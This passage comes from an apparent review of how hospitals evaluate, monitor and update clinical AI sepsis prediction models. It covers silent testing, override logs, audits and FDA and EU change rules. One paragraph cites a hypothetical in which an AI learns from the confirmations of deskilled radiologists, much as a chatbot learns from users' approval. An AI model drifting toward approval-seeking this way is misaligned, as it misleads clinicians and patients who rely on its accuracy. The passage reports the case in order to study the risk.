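Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the second version for nearly six months at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham without showing anyone the scores. Using the same general definition of sepsis as Wong and colleagues, they found an AUC of 0.89, well within the range found at the four health systems. The alerts therefore probably did not produce much of the improvement.

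The results of the silent test also depended on the definition of sepsis. The same patients included 5,832, 3,881 or 2,366 cases under three definitions, and the AUC varied from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital that changed definitions and model versions at the same time could mistake the effect of the new definition for an improvement in the model. When Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC by the main definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This suggests that some of the model's accuracy still depends on scores produced after a clinician has become concerned, although leaving out scores from after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics caused no such drop.

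Wong and colleagues' headline figures also exclude people who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. They left these patients out on Epic's advice, because scores at that stage are unreliable. At Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so the threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught about 42% of the total.

False alarms remain common. Unless the hospital suppresses repeat alerts, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that used another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

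Organisations have been slow to adopt the revision. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version and that more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently at their sites, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care and could not turn them off. This workflow lock-in made the tool harder to evaluate as well as to remove.

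Neither study shows whether patients did better with the new version. The averages also do not show how many cases the old version caught and the new one missed, the number that matters for update compatibility.

### Overrides, audits and silent running

A hospital that cannot wait for a large study needs a routine way to spot errors. The cheapest method is to record when and why staff override the tool.

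Overrides are an unreliable record of false alarms. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,463 patients whose records later showed sepsis, who in most cases received at least four days of antibiotics, and whose alert a clinician had evaluated within three hours. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts, or 29%. Dismissals were more common in the evening and at night, and when patients lacked typical symptoms. Some may have been reasonable, because the clinician was judging whether the patient had sepsis at that moment. But a developer who treated every dismissal as a false alarm would have mislabelled hundreds of real cases. Retraining on those labels could teach the model not to flag patients without typical symptoms, whom clinicians are most likely to miss.

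Asking clinicians why they overrode an alert helps, since "already treating" and "no sign of infection" mean different things, but a busy clinician may just pick the first reason on the list. Override records also leave out the cases a tool misses, such as the 18% of sepsis patients TREWS did not flag.

Agreement can be just as uninformative. If staff confirm all 200 alerts in the invented example, the tool looks perfect in the log, even though 120 of the alerts are wrong. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a similar case in radiology, in which doctors whose skills have faded confirm an AI's suggestions and the AI then learns from those confirmations, much as a chatbot can learn from its users' approval.

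Random audits can find errors that no user noticed, provided they include patients the tool did not flag and reviewers judge each case before seeing the tool's output. They also need many cases. In the invented example, a reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen unflagged charts would find two or three misses. Dutta and colleagues checked 35 random records to confirm that their computer searches and sepsis definitions were working. A small sample was sensible for that purpose, but at their sepsis rate, 35 records drawn from all patients would contain only about one case of sepsis.

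Running a tool silently, as Mass General Brigham did, gives the cleanest measure of its accuracy because nobody can act on its output. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends this as the first stage of deployment, then a small trial of how staff use the tool, then a study of whether patients benefit. The later stages are still needed because silent running does not show whether staff will check the alerts.

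| Signal | If staff work around the tool | If staff accept everything |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides with reasons | They may dismiss alerts unread or give a convenient reason, so a good tool looks bad | There are no overrides, so a bad tool looks good |
| Random audits | The chart may omit the workaround, so reviewers credit the tool with a result that staff achieved without it | The chart may lack the tests that would have revealed a miss |
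| Silent running | It still measures accuracy, but not whether the tool is any use in practice | It still measures accuracy, but not how many errors would get past the staff |

Delay is a problem for every method that depends on outcomes. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier result as a warning sign, such as survival to five days for a model that predicts survival to 30 days. This would reveal some faults about three weeks sooner, but not those that affect only later deaths.

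### Rules on changing medical AI

Balcarcel and colleagues point out that regulators have traditionally assumed a medical device stays the same once it is on sale. Since late 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), setting out which changes they expect to make, how they will test them and what results they will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

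This could speed up useful revisions, but that depends on the test data. A retrained sepsis model could pass a test on last year's records and still have learned not to flag patients who did well only because an earlier alert led to treatment. A plan for such a tool should therefore specify where the manufacturer will get data that the tool has not influenced.

The European Union's AI Act also allows changes that a developer has specified in advance. In *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, El‐Sayed, Geelani and colleagues (2026) explain that the Act classes most medical AI as high risk and requires human oversight and monitoring after sale. Those requirements had not yet taken effect for medical devices in late 2026, though the EU's existing device rules already require manufacturers to monitor their products. El‐Sayed and colleagues also summarise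 a BMJ guideline on colonoscopy software, which warned that regulation may let developers modify their algorithms without a formal reassessment of new evidence.

Monitoring seems to be rare in practice. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found that researchers had tested only 27% of them on data from outside the original setting. A low number of recalls would therefore be weak evidence that these tools are reliable, because a manufacturer can recall a device only for a fault somebody has found.

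The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, has proposed that hospitals retest AI devices at regular intervals, with longer gaps for those that prove stable. This would not require hospitals to see the manufacturer's code or manufacturers to see patients' data. If the test cases had independently confirmed diagnoses, outcome feedback would not distort the results. But somebody would have to keep adding new cases, or the tests would miss a decline that affects only new kinds of patients.
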